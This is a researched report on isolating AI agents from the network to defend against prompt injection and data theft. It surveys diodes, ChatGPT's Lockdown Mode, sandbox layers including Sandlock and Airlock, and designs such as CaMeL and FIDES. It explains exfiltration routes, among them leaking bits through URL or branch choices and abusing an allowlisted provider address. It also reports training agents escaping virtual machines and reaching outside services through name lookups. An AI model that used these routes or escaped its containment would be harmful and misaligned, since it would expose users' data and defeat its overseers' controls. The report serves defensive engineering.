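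An inward diode does not remove planted instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) lists content filters, malware scanning and logging alongside diodes as common components of systems that connect networks of different sensitivity, and warns that securing these systems takes more than installing a diode. The agent's answer also needs a separate outbound path with its own check. GCSB, a New Zealand government intelligence agency, describes the need for separate paths as an advantage in its security manual, because they make it much harder for an attacker to get in and take data out by the same route.

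A diode also rules out a model hosted by an outside provider, because using one requires traffic in both directions. A company that wants a diode around the whole agent must run the model on its own hardware inside the protected network.

### Pushing data out of industrial systems

Operators of power stations and water plants already use one-way transfers, and governments now recommend similar designs for AI. On 3 December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computer systems that control physical equipment, such as the gates of a dam.

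CISA and its partners recommend that operators push data from the control network to AI systems without giving those systems persistent access to the network. Operators can limit what they send to the summaries or measurements the AI system needs. If data must cross into business networks, the agencies advise one-way transfers and audited staging buffers, which store the data in transit and keep a record of what passes through. These measures are meant to prevent attackers from using the AI system as a permanent route into the plant.

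The agencies expect language models to work mainly on the business side, possibly with exported data. They think operators "almost certainly" should not use such models to make safety decisions. They also suggest asking vendors whether their AI products can run on the operator's premises or without a constant internet connection.

Many of the same agencies also produced a joint guide in 2026 on connecting such systems, NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* summarises the guide as heavily emphasising a "push-only" design, and presents one-way hardware as a strong way to enforce this. Waterfall sells such hardware, so it has an interest in that reading.

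The 2025 guidance protects the plant from the AI system but doesn't require the AI system to be isolated. An agent on the business side could therefore receive the plant's readings through a one-way transfer and still leak them over the web. CISA and its partners point out that process measurements can reveal an organisation's activities. An operator that also wants to protect the readings would need to cut off the agent's outbound access.

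### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

The best-known product setting of this kind is Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT, which replaces live browsing with stored copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (13 February 2026) introduced it for the business, education and healthcare versions. OpenAI said it was meant for a small group of highly security-conscious users, such as executives and security teams, and that most people didn't need it. On 4 June, the company began extending it to personal accounts and self-managed small-business accounts.

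In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached content, and OpenAI says in its announcement that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network" during browsing. An attacker who runs a website therefore can't see which of the site's cached pages ChatGPT opens. The user may get outdated search results, or none.

The mode also disables or restricts several other features:

- Deep research, which prepares long reports from web sources, and agent mode are off.
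- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse them, though it can work with files the user uploads.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and can't retrieve them from the web. Users can still upload images or generate new ones.
- Users can't let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, connect to the network.
- On personal and self-managed business accounts, OpenAI blocks live access to outside services, and actions that change data in them, where these conflict with the mode's protections. Finances in ChatGPT and the shopping agent don't work at all.

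The mode doesn't affect memory, file uploads, conversation sharing, network access in Codex, or whether OpenAI may train on the user's conversations. Personal users can turn it off for a single chat. If memory is on, a planted instruction might get into memory during a locked chat and take effect in an unlocked one. Lampson's rule against keeping data was meant to prevent this kind of leak between runs.

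Larger organisations have to make more decisions themselves. In workspaces that an administrator manages, the mode doesn't automatically switch off every connected app, so the administrator decides which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI's current help page puts them into two groups:

| OpenAI's rating | App or action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, not recommended | Any read or write action in an untrusted app | The app itself may be hostile |
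| High risk, not recommended | Write actions in a trusted app, if many people or unknown people can see the result | An attacker may be one of them |
| Medium risk | Write actions in a trusted app, if only trusted people can see the result | They change something, so they are riskier than reading |
| Medium risk | Read actions in a trusted app | They change nothing, but can supply secrets for an attacker to steal |
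| Medium risk | Indexed sources that an administrator manages | They avoid some live requests, but can still expose sensitive data |

No category counts as low risk. It makes sense to distinguish between kinds of write action, because a change can carry a message to anyone who sees it. If the accounts agent could enter payments through a connected banking app, that action would be high risk under OpenAI's criteria, no matter how trustworthy the bank is, because suppliers see the payments they receive.

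Indexed sources apply the stored-copy method to a company's own documents. ChatGPT searches an existing index instead of querying the service that stores the documents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reported that when the mode reached personal accounts, it blocked live connectors but still allowed those with synced data. Synced connectors were rated lower risk because querying them triggers no live network request.

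OpenAI has since moved partly in the other direction. According to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), on 16 October the company retired administrator-managed sync connectors and told customers to use real-time apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams instead. Users get fresher documents, but the services storing those documents now receive live requests. An outside attacker normally can't see a request to a company's own Google Drive, so the extra risk may be small. Still, the change shows that companies can't assume a stored-copy option will remain available.

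OpenAI warns that data could still leak in this mode through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features, or undiscovered techniques. Planted instructions can still reach the model, for instance in a cached page.

Willison (2026) thinks Lockdown Mode looks really good, but he concludes that if users need it for robust protection, ChatGPT's default settings don't provide that protection. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT with the mode on loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. Someone who mainly asks questions about uploaded documents would lose much less.

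### Which links an agent may open

Outside Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can fetch live pages, and OpenAI limits what information their URLs can reveal. The company considered allowing only well-known sites, but found that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on a trusted site can end on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, which could train people to click through warnings without reading them.

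OpenAI instead checks the exact address. A program called a crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before the agent automatically loads a page or an image, the system looks for its address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, the agent may load it. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

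The rule works because an address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Suppose the accounts agent tried to open a new address with a supplier's price in it. The crawler would probably never have encountered that address, so the agent couldn't load it without the user's approval. Some sites opt out of OpenAI's catalogue, and ChatGPT users must confirm every link to them.

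OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls the mechanism Safe Url and says it covers navigation and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and navigation in deep research, as well as links in ordinary chats. If the system detects that information from the conversation would go to a third party, it shows the user what would be sent or blocks the request.

These link rules give a weaker guarantee than cached browsing. When ChatGPT opens a stored page in Lockdown Mode, the website receives no request. The link rules allow a live request, so the website's owner can learn from the agent's choice of page, but the user gets current content from any page the crawler already knows. OpenAI claims only that the rules prevent quiet leaks through the address itself. It does not promise that the page is trustworthy or free of planted instructions.

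Rehberger, who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, calls the rules a significant improvement in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He points out that an agent can still leak some bits through its choice among known addresses, which OpenAI also acknowledges in its paper. He suggests storing each response for a few minutes, or preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session.

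A ban on repeat visits helps most when the attacker has few pages. With four pages, ten requests could carry 20 bits, but without repeats the agent could make at most four visits, which carry about 6 bits. With 64 pages, the ban would only reduce what ten requests could carry from 60 bits to about 59. Limiting the total number of requests would help more in that case.

Rehberger also worries that developers inside OpenAI may not apply the link check everywhere. He had earlier found that the company's macOS and iOS apps lacked the first version of the protection. Blocking outbound network access also protects features where developers forgot to add the check.

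## Products and prototypes: how the network boundary is enforced

A company can block an agent's outbound access with anything from a setting that programs may ignore to a processor that keeps two virtual machines apart. These methods differ mainly in what must keep working for the block to hold after an attacker takes control of the agent. Asking the user to approve each connection cannot replace any of them. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and the more requests people see, the less attention they pay to each.

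The table lists the layers from weakest to strongest. The kernel, the core of an operating system, handles programs' requests to use files and the network.

| Layer | What stops a forbidden connection | What the company must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy settings | Programs send their traffic to a proxy, which checks the destination | Every program the agent runs |
| Network namespace | The agent's programs have no network interface that leads outside | The host computer's kernel |
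| System-call and file restrictions | The kernel rejects the request, or a supervisor program checks it first | The host's kernel and the supervisor |
| Virtual machine | The agent has its own kernel, and its traffic can leave only through the host | The software that runs virtual machines, and the host's proxy |
| Supervisor outside the agent's machine | A separate machine or container makes every connection for the agent | The supervisor, and the host that keeps the two apart |
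| Hardware-isolated virtual machines | The same, but the processor keeps the two machines apart | The processor, its firmware and the supervisor |

Most products combine several of these.

### Proxy settings and network namespaces

Many programs send their web traffic through a proxy if a setting names one. A program that ignores the setting connects directly, and an agent that can write code can write such a program. The setting alone therefore prevents only accidental direct connections.

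Controls built into the agent's own software have a similar weakness. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that such a control can inspect a command before it runs, but can't monitor or restrict the other programs that the command starts. NVIDIA therefore recommends enforcing the rules in the operating system, where they apply to every process, however it was started.

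A network namespace is a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own view of the network. If that view contains no interface to the outside, programs in the group cannot connect directly to outside systems. The operator can then leave a single opening to a proxy outside the namespace, so all external traffic must pass through it. Anthropic's open-source Sandbox Runtime works this way on Linux. Anthropic built it for Claude Code, where it cut permission requests by 84% because commands inside the sandbox no longer needed individual approval.

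The opening is usually a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same computer. Other Unix sockets can weaken the namespace's isolation, because the program at the other end may have its own network access. GitLab, a platform for software development, runs its agents inside Sandbox Runtime. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a setting, off by default, that allows access to every Unix socket on the host. It advises customers to turn the setting on only when necessary and in trusted environments.

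### System calls and Sandlock

All the processes on a computer share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape its namespace. Two other Linux features, seccomp and Landlock, reduce that risk. Programs use the kernel's services through system calls, and seccomp lets a process restrict itself to the calls it needs, which leaves an attacker fewer to exploit. Landlock limits the files and network ports that the remaining calls can reach. Neither requires administrator rights, and a process can't remove the restrictions once they apply.

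Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, combine the two in a sandbox for agents that run many short commands on a developer's computer. Rules that are fixed in advance, such as which folders a command may read, go straight to the kernel. A rule about particular hosts requires checking each address as a program tries to reach it, so a supervisor process outside the sandbox handles it:

1. When a program asks to connect, the kernel pauses it and notifies the supervisor.
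2. The supervisor copies the address out of the program's memory and checks the copy against an allowlist.
3. If the list permits the address, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its own copy. Otherwise the request fails.

Working from a copy prevents a race in which another part of the program changes the address after the check. The supervisor also looks up each permitted site's IP address only once, when the sandbox starts, so nobody can redirect the site's name to a different machine later.

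Wang and Zheng assume that attackers may influence both the commands and the data, but trust the host's kernel, the supervisor and the agent software that launches the sandbox. They exclude kernel flaws and side channels such as timing. They recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly, for hostile programs from many customers on one machine.

Sandlock adds little overhead. On the researchers' workstation, it added about 5 milliseconds to a short command, and the whole run was 44 times faster than with Docker, a common tool for running software in containers. A database handled 75,200 write requests a second inside the sandbox and 75,500 outside it. Checking individual network messages adds more overhead because the supervisor has to handle each one. The round trip for a small message rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is still negligible compared with a model call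 that takes seconds.

There is much less evidence about security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or reach an unlisted host, and all ten came out as the rules required. The checks show that the rules work as written, but they did not test the supervisor for mistakes, which a determined attacker would look for.

### Virtual machines and outside supervisors

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw gains control of only that machine. To reach the host, the agent needs a second flaw, either in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or in something the host shares with the virtual machine.

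Docker's sandboxes run each agent in a microVM, where the agent has full administrator rights. Ordinary connections can leave only through a proxy on the host, which blocks every destination that the network policy doesn't list. The sandbox also blocks UDP unless the user turns on an experimental feature and allows UDP in the policy.

Anthropic used a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, because it didn't expect office workers to judge whether a shell command was safe. Of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, only the two that operate outside the virtual machine's kernel would still work if an agent gained complete control inside it. Buyers of any sandbox could usefully ask which of its controls would still work in that situation.

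Exceptions can weaken a virtual machine too. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user can lead that process to run a command without them. The first version of Cowork kept the entire agent inside the virtual machine, so no component could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine because any fault in starting the machine made Cowork unusable. The agent's code still runs inside it, under the same file and network controls.

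Connected tools are also a gap in both Cowork and Docker's sandboxes, where the agent can use local tool servers that run outside the virtual machine with the host's access.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents, separates the agent from the program that supervises it. The agent runs in one container with a small helper, called the broker, and the supervisor runs in another. The broker intercepts each connection attempt and passes it to the supervisor, which checks it against the user's policy, adds any credentials and opens the real connection. An outer barrier blocks every network path from the agent's container except the one to the supervisor, so an agent that takes over the broker can still only make requests to the supervisor. But if both containers share a host, an agent that breaks out to the host could also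 take over the supervisor.

Developers disagree somewhat about how likely a breakout is. Anthropic has found the hypervisors and kernel filters in its products dependable, and says its most consequential failure was in a proxy it wrote itself. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents OpenAI assigned to attack its own defences found flaws that let them escape from virtual machines. These findings are compatible, since OpenAI spent a vast amount of computing power looking for flaws. A company that runs ordinary agents on suppliers' invoices should probably worry about its proxy first.

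### Airlock

Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock for the case where the agent has escaped its sandbox, taken over its machine's kernel and may be colluding with the host. Airlock uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the computer's owner and hypervisor. The agent runs in one, the workload machine. OpenShell's supervisor runs in a second, the Airlock machine, which also holds the credentials and keeps the logs.

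The workload machine has only two devices that lead outside it, one for network traffic and one for files, and the Airlock machine operates both. A connection works like this:

1. A program tries to connect. The broker puts the request in a region of memory that only the two machines can read.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the kind of web request against the user's policy.
3. If the connection is a new encrypted one, the Airlock machine records it in an append-only ledger hosted elsewhere, and waits for the receipt.
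4. The supervisor opens the connection. The agent only ever has fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in requests that the policy permits.

An agent that controls its own kernel can forge requests, but the supervisor checks them the same way it checks genuine ones. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine as well, he can add false entries to the ledger but can't remove earlier ones. At most, he could make the ledger lose the last few seconds of some records, but no records of encrypted web connections.

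The two machines constantly have to notify each other that data is waiting. The usual method goes through the host and took a median of 38.5 microseconds for a round trip. Airlock's modified firmware delivers the signal directly, which took 9.9 microseconds. Socket throughput for bulk transfers was 51 to 70 percent lower than between two programs on one machine. Even the slowest transfer ran at about 4 gigabits a second, far more than an agent needs to read invoices.

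The effect on complete tasks was small. Across 12 tasks, each run six times, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Over 70% of that time was spent waiting for the model, which Airlock doesn't affect. The ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, mostly because each new encrypted connection had to wait about a quarter of a second for its receipt.

These timings are approximate. Airlock relies on a feature of Arm processors, the Confidential Compute Architecture, that no chip on sale offered at the time of the research. The researchers therefore measured speed on a cheap circuit board that imitates the feature in software, without the hardware protection. They did not test the system by attacking it, so the evidence for its security is limited to reasoning about the design.

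The guarantees also depend on the Airlock machine handling hostile requests correctly, and a mistake in its full Linux kernel, the supervisor, the policy software or the programs behind both devices could undermine them. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, flaws in the processor or firmware, denial of service, incorrect answers from the agent, and misuse of remote services that the policy allows. They have reduced covert channels but not eliminated them. For example, the workload machine still hands control to the host when it reads certain device settings, and a colluding host could receive a message through the values or the timing.

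Excluding permitted services matters most for ordinary companies. Airlock enforces whatever policy the user writes, so it isolates an agent only if the policy is nearly empty. If the accounts agent's policy allowed a file-sharing site, Airlock would log the connection but still let the agent upload the ledger there.

### Connections that remain

A supposedly closed system usually keeps a few connections it needs to operate, and each is a possible way out. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reduced the connections available during training but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's attacking agents then gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every one of these services. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access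 and gives them stored web pages to browse.

| Connection | Remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Run the model locally, or use a relay that carries only model calls | With a relay, the provider still receives the context |
| Package installation | Install everything before the agent starts | A malicious package could act during installation |
| Name lookup | Provide no outside resolver | Very little, if the relay's address is fixed in advance |
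| Logging | Send records one way, to a store inside the company | The agent can influence what the records contain |
| Authentication | Keep credentials in the relay, outside the sandbox | The agent can still use whatever access the relay provides |

**Model calls.** A relay has to check more than the address, because a provider usually offers other services at the same address. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own address, which the product needs to work. Someone showed that a planted instruction could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account at that address. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address. It added a proxy that accepts only requests with the virtual machine's own session token and blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual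 machine, so an agent with complete control of the machine might be able to bypass it.

A stricter relay would sit outside the agent's machine and build each request itself. It would take only the text from the agent, then add the key, the model's name and fixed settings with the provider's web tools turned off.

Some products need network access for more than calling a model. GitLab's *Configure flow execution* explains that the program running an agent task keeps a connection open to GitLab's workflow service and carries out file and Git operations as the model directs. GitLab's sandbox therefore always permits connections to two names for the local machine, the workflow service, and the customer's GitLab site, and customers can't remove any of these four destinations. For users of the public gitlab.com, anyone can open an account on that last site. A hijacked agent with permission to post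 publicly there could publish what it had read.

**Package installation.** Coding agents often need the software libraries that a project depends on. OpenAI (2025) introduced Codex as a cloud agent that installs these before the model starts work. The system prepares a container with the user's code and the libraries and tools the user has specified, then turns off internet access. The model can then run tests and edit files, but it never has a connection while it reads untrusted data. Setup still runs other people's software with a connection open, so secrets should stay out of the container until setup is over.

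The version of Codex that runs on a user's own computer also starts without a connection. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, its built-in workspace profile disables network access for the commands Codex runs, and a command that has to download a library needs extra permission. The sandbox uses the operating system's restrictions instead of a virtual machine because many developers' tools depend on how their computer is set up.

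GitLab lets customers run a set-up script before the agent starts, but warns that this script runs outside the sandbox with the access tokens of whoever started the task. Anyone who can change the script can therefore affect what runs with a colleague's credentials. For customers with strict compliance rules, GitLab also supplies a container image, a ready-made package of software, that needs no internet access while the agent runs.

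Developers can instead leave package sites on the allowlist. GitLab's optional list of well over a hundred recommended domains includes code-sharing sites and cloud storage services where anyone can create an account, and GitLab warns that an agent could use them to leak data. InfoQ (2026) adds that an agent, unlike conventional software, can reason about how to exploit an approved service. Pre-installing packages is safer when the developer knows which ones the task requires.

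**Name lookup.** NVIDIA recommends limiting name lookups to designated, trusted resolvers (the servers that answer them). This helps only if the resolver refuses unfamiliar names. After an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, OpenAI restricted them to a short list of domains and record types, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. It also added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough alone. The accounts agent needs no resolver because its only connection goes to the relay.

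**Logging.** Isolation makes an agent harder to monitor because security software on the host can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine, for example, which troubled some of Anthropic's business customers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A log server that accepts records and never replies would let a customer monitor the agent live without giving instructions a way back in, and a data diode could enforce the one-way flow. The customer should own the server, because using an outside logging service would send data outside the company. Staff who read the logs should also treat them as untrusted, because a planted instruction can make the agent write text into them.

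**Authentication.** Like Anthropic's proxy for its hosted agents, Docker's proxy keeps keys out of the agent's machine. It adds the keys to outgoing requests, so the agent may still be able to misuse them. If a program on the developer's host holds SSH keys, which give access to other computers, Docker's sandbox can get signatures from it without seeing the keys. An isolated agent should not have this connection, because it could use the signatures to log in to another computer.

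### Comparing the defaults

NVIDIA's security team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents: blocking network access to arbitrary sites, writes to files outside the workspace (the folder the agent works in), and writes to configuration files anywhere. It also recommends using a separate kernel, limiting reads outside the workspace, and keeping secrets away from the agent.

| Control | Codex on the user's computer | Docker's sandboxes | Sandbox Runtime in GitLab |
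|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Off | Listed destinations only, with some broad entries in the default list | The four fixed destinations, plus any that the customer adds |
| Writing files | Inside the workspace | Anywhere in its own virtual machine, and in any folder the user shares with write access | The working folder and a temporary folder |
| Writing configuration files | Git's folder and Codex's own settings are read-only | Possible in a directly shared folder | The sandbox's own settings are protected |
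| Separate kernel | No | Yes | No |
| Secrets | Sensitive files elsewhere on the computer may be readable | The proxy holds the keys | SSH keys are unreadable, and the agent sees only the variables it needs |

None of the three follows all of NVIDIA's advice by default. Codex has the strictest network setting but lets the agent read most files on the computer, because compilers and other tools need files from many places. Docker isolates the agent most strongly but has a looser allowlist. Docker warns that one default entry covers many Google services besides AI, and suggests that users remove entries they don't need.

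The rule on configuration files matters because many development tools automatically run instructions from files in a project, for instance when someone saves a change. An agent without a network connection could alter such a file, and the altered instructions would later run outside the sandbox with the user's own access. OpenAI acknowledges that this could happen through a library installed in the workspace, and that the change might not appear in the usual list of modified files. Docker gives a similar warning and offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy of the project.

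The accounts agent can avoid this problem more easily than a coding agent, because its only output is a list of payments. If the output check accepts only supplier names and amounts, no file that could run as a program leaves the sandbox.

In GitLab, administrators and project owners share control of the settings. A project can add blocked domains in both strict and flexible modes, but it can add permitted domains only in flexible mode. GitLab reads a project's configuration only from the main version of its code, so a hijacked agent can't widen its own allowlist until someone merges the change.

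### Failing open and failing closed

Any of these layers can fail to start. A system fails open if it then keeps running without protection, and fails closed if it stops.

GitLab's sandbox fails open by default. It needs Sandbox Runtime in the container's image and the operating system's permission to create the necessary namespaces. If either is missing, the agent's task runs anyway. The log shows a warning, but the network rules don't apply, and the agent can reach any site that the underlying machine can reach. GitLab notes that a task can run normally while unprotected, so a customer might never notice that their allowlist had no effect.

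GitLab chose this default so that customers' work would continue, and stopping does disrupt that work. In June 2026, a change to the default configuration prevented many flows from starting while the sandbox was on. GitLab's incident report, *2026-06-03* (2026), attributes the fault to the sandbox's proxy, which did not support the type of connection the flows used. Cowork had a similar problem when its virtual machine wouldn't start, but Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and left the network controls on.

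Since version 19.6, GitLab has had a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead of running without the sandbox. Administrators or owners of a top-level group can turn it on, and individual projects can't override it. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* already fails closed, giving an agent no tools if the service that determines which tools it may use has a persistent error.

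Sandlock also fails closed. It won't start on a version of Linux that lacks the features it needs, and it denies any operation it can't check reliably. This is the better default for an agent that handles secrets. If the accounts agent stops for a morning, the company pays some invoices late, which is less harmful than running the agent unprotected, when one planted instruction could expose every supplier's prices.

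GitLab's newer setting checks whether the sandbox command, `srt`, exists in the job, so a project that uses a custom image or a set-up script can supply a different program under that name. GitLab says the setting can't guarantee isolation for such projects. It suggests also restricting outbound traffic where the jobs run, for example with a firewall on the host machine, because that restriction would apply even if the sandbox hadn't started. GitLab also shows customers how to run a test flow that prints what the sandbox allowed and blocked.

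## Designs that separate reading untrusted data from acting on the network

Some jobs need both untrusted data and a network connection. An accounts department, for example, must read suppliers' invoices and send payments through its bank. It can split the job into stages, so the stage that reads the invoices has no network connection and the stage that contacts the bank never receives the text of an invoice.

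Wang and Zheng recommend this split because a single legitimate job often needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Their sandbox, Sandlock, can run each stage under its own restrictions and connect the stages with a pipe, a one-way channel between programs. An attacker who hijacks the reading stage gains no network access. But Sandlock doesn't control what goes through the pipe, so a hijacked reading stage can still pass on false or harmful data. It also can't check whether the developer divided the job sensibly.

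Many popular agents do not separate reading untrusted data from acting on the network. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, which run on users' own computers and can install new abilities. All four, including IronClaw, which its developers designed with security as a main goal, put trusted and untrusted data into the same context. By contrast, the survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a common trend in research towards enforcing boundaries through the system's structure instead of through instructions in a prompt.

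### From two models to six patterns

Willison proposed an early version of the split, called the dual LLM pattern, in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's instructions, plans the work and uses tools, but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and has no tools. An ordinary program between them, the orchestrator, stores each of the quarantined model's answers under a label such as DATE. The privileged model can put DATE into an email without seeing the date, and the orchestrator fills in the real value before the email goes out.

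This protects the plan but not necessarily secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent of this type that answers messages and has private notes. An attacker's message can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model copy the notes into its draft reply. The quarantined model has no network connection, but the rest of the system then sends the reply as planned.

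*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into six patterns. The patterns are based on the rule that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | Use for an isolated reader |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Little, because it doesn't read the data |
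| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data | Some, but the data can still change what each action contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | High |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model acts and a quarantined model reads | High, if the answers are restricted |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before anything reads the outside data, and the program calls quarantined models | High, but it needs more software |
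| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the context once the model has acted on it | Little, because it guards against hostile requests |

 

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a stricter version of plan-then-execute, in which software checks the finished plan against fixed security rules before any of it runs. A fixed plan can still allow harm. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. An instruction planted in the calendar can rewrite the whole email, though it can't add a recipient.

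Map-reduce suits an isolated reader better. The same researchers give the example of an agent that has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice, and a later step collects the matching files and sends the email. A malicious file can cause the model reading it to wrongly mark it as an invoice, but the file's author could have achieved the same result by submitting a real invoice. The malicious file can't affect how the other models classify the other files.

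### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known system of the code-then-execute type. It adds labels that record where each value came from and where it may go. Suppose a member of staff asks it to find the delivery date in Supplier B's latest email and send it to the warehouse manager:

1. A planning model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date and sends it to the manager.
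2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and only returns the date.
4. The interpreter labels the date as coming from Supplier B's email.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy that someone wrote in advance. If the policy doesn't allow this value to go to this recipient, the interpreter blocks the message.

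A planted instruction in the email can produce a false date, but it can't add a step or change the recipient. The labels matter more when the request depends on untrusted data. If the member of staff had asked CaMeL to send a price list to the address given in the email, the attacker would control the address. A policy could then block the price list because the address came from an outsider.

Labels can miss information revealed by which step a program runs. In another example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the plan takes a different branch depending on the quarantined model's answer. An attacker can make that answer depend on the private notes, then learn one bit about them by watching which branch runs. This works even when every value is labelled correctly, because the choice of branch has no label. A plan that repeats such a choice for each of 100 emails could leak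 up to 100 bits.

CaMeL has to write its whole program before it sees any data, so it can't handle a request such as "do whatever the supplier's email asks" or change its approach when a website returns an unexpected error.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner work step by step, as an ordinary agent does, instead of following a fixed program. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trustworthy and one for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). When FIDES combines two documents, the result is trustworthy only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it.

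Developers can then apply one or both of two rules to each of the agent's tools. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The second lets the agent send data only to people whom the data's label allows to read it.

If a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data under a variable name and gives the planner only the name. The planner can query a quarantined model about the contents and require an answer of a fixed type. For example, a user might ask FIDES to check his last three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in his calendar. The quarantined model first returns yes or no, which the planner uses to decide whether to continue. This answer carries only one bit, so it has no room for a planted instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting details, which go into the calendar without passing through the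 planner.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. They paired each task with every planted instruction designed for the same setting. The table gives results with OpenAI's GPT-4o and averages task completion over the four settings. The attack counts leave out cases the researchers thought the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

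| Planner | Tasks completed, rules off | Tasks completed, rules on | Successful attacks, rules off | Successful attacks, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84% | 42% | 152 | 0 |
| Agent that can't open untrusted results | 47% | 46% | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 61% | 50% | 21 | 0 |

With the rules on, no attack succeeded against any planner, so the choice of planner affects only how much useful work the agent can still do. FIDES preserves the most on average. With the rules off, FIDES let 21 attacks through because nothing stopped the planner from opening untrusted variables and continuing. Hiding untrusted data from the planner helps only if software also restricts what the planner can do after reading it.

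The protected agent still completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected one, 50% against 84%. Part of the gap arose because GPT-4o, an old model, often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, and the rules turned off, FIDES came within 6.3 percentage points of the ordinary agent. Other tasks failed by design, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules exist to prevent.

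Costa and colleagues don't claim noninterference for FIDES. An outsider who sees the order of its tool calls may still learn something from them, as with CaMeL's branches. The researchers considered noninterference impractical because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. They didn't measure FIDES's overhead, but the calls to the quarantined model add time and tokens.

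### GAAP

CaMeL and FIDES both trust the user's request. GAAP, the system presented in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026), does not, because people paste text from websites into their prompts. It also assumes that the model and its provider may be hostile. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so a planted instruction can still change what the agent does as long as no private data leaks.

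GAAP keeps private details in a database and gives the model only the name of each item. To check in for a flight, the model writes a plan that uses "date of birth", and GAAP's interpreter inserts the actual date. Before each call to an outside service, the interpreter checks whether the user has allowed that service to have that item. If the user hasn't decided yet, GAAP prompts them and saves the answer. It also records every disclosure. If the airline later returns a booking confirmation, GAAP assumes the confirmation may contain the passport number sent to the airline earlier, and checks permissions before the agent forwards it to a friend.

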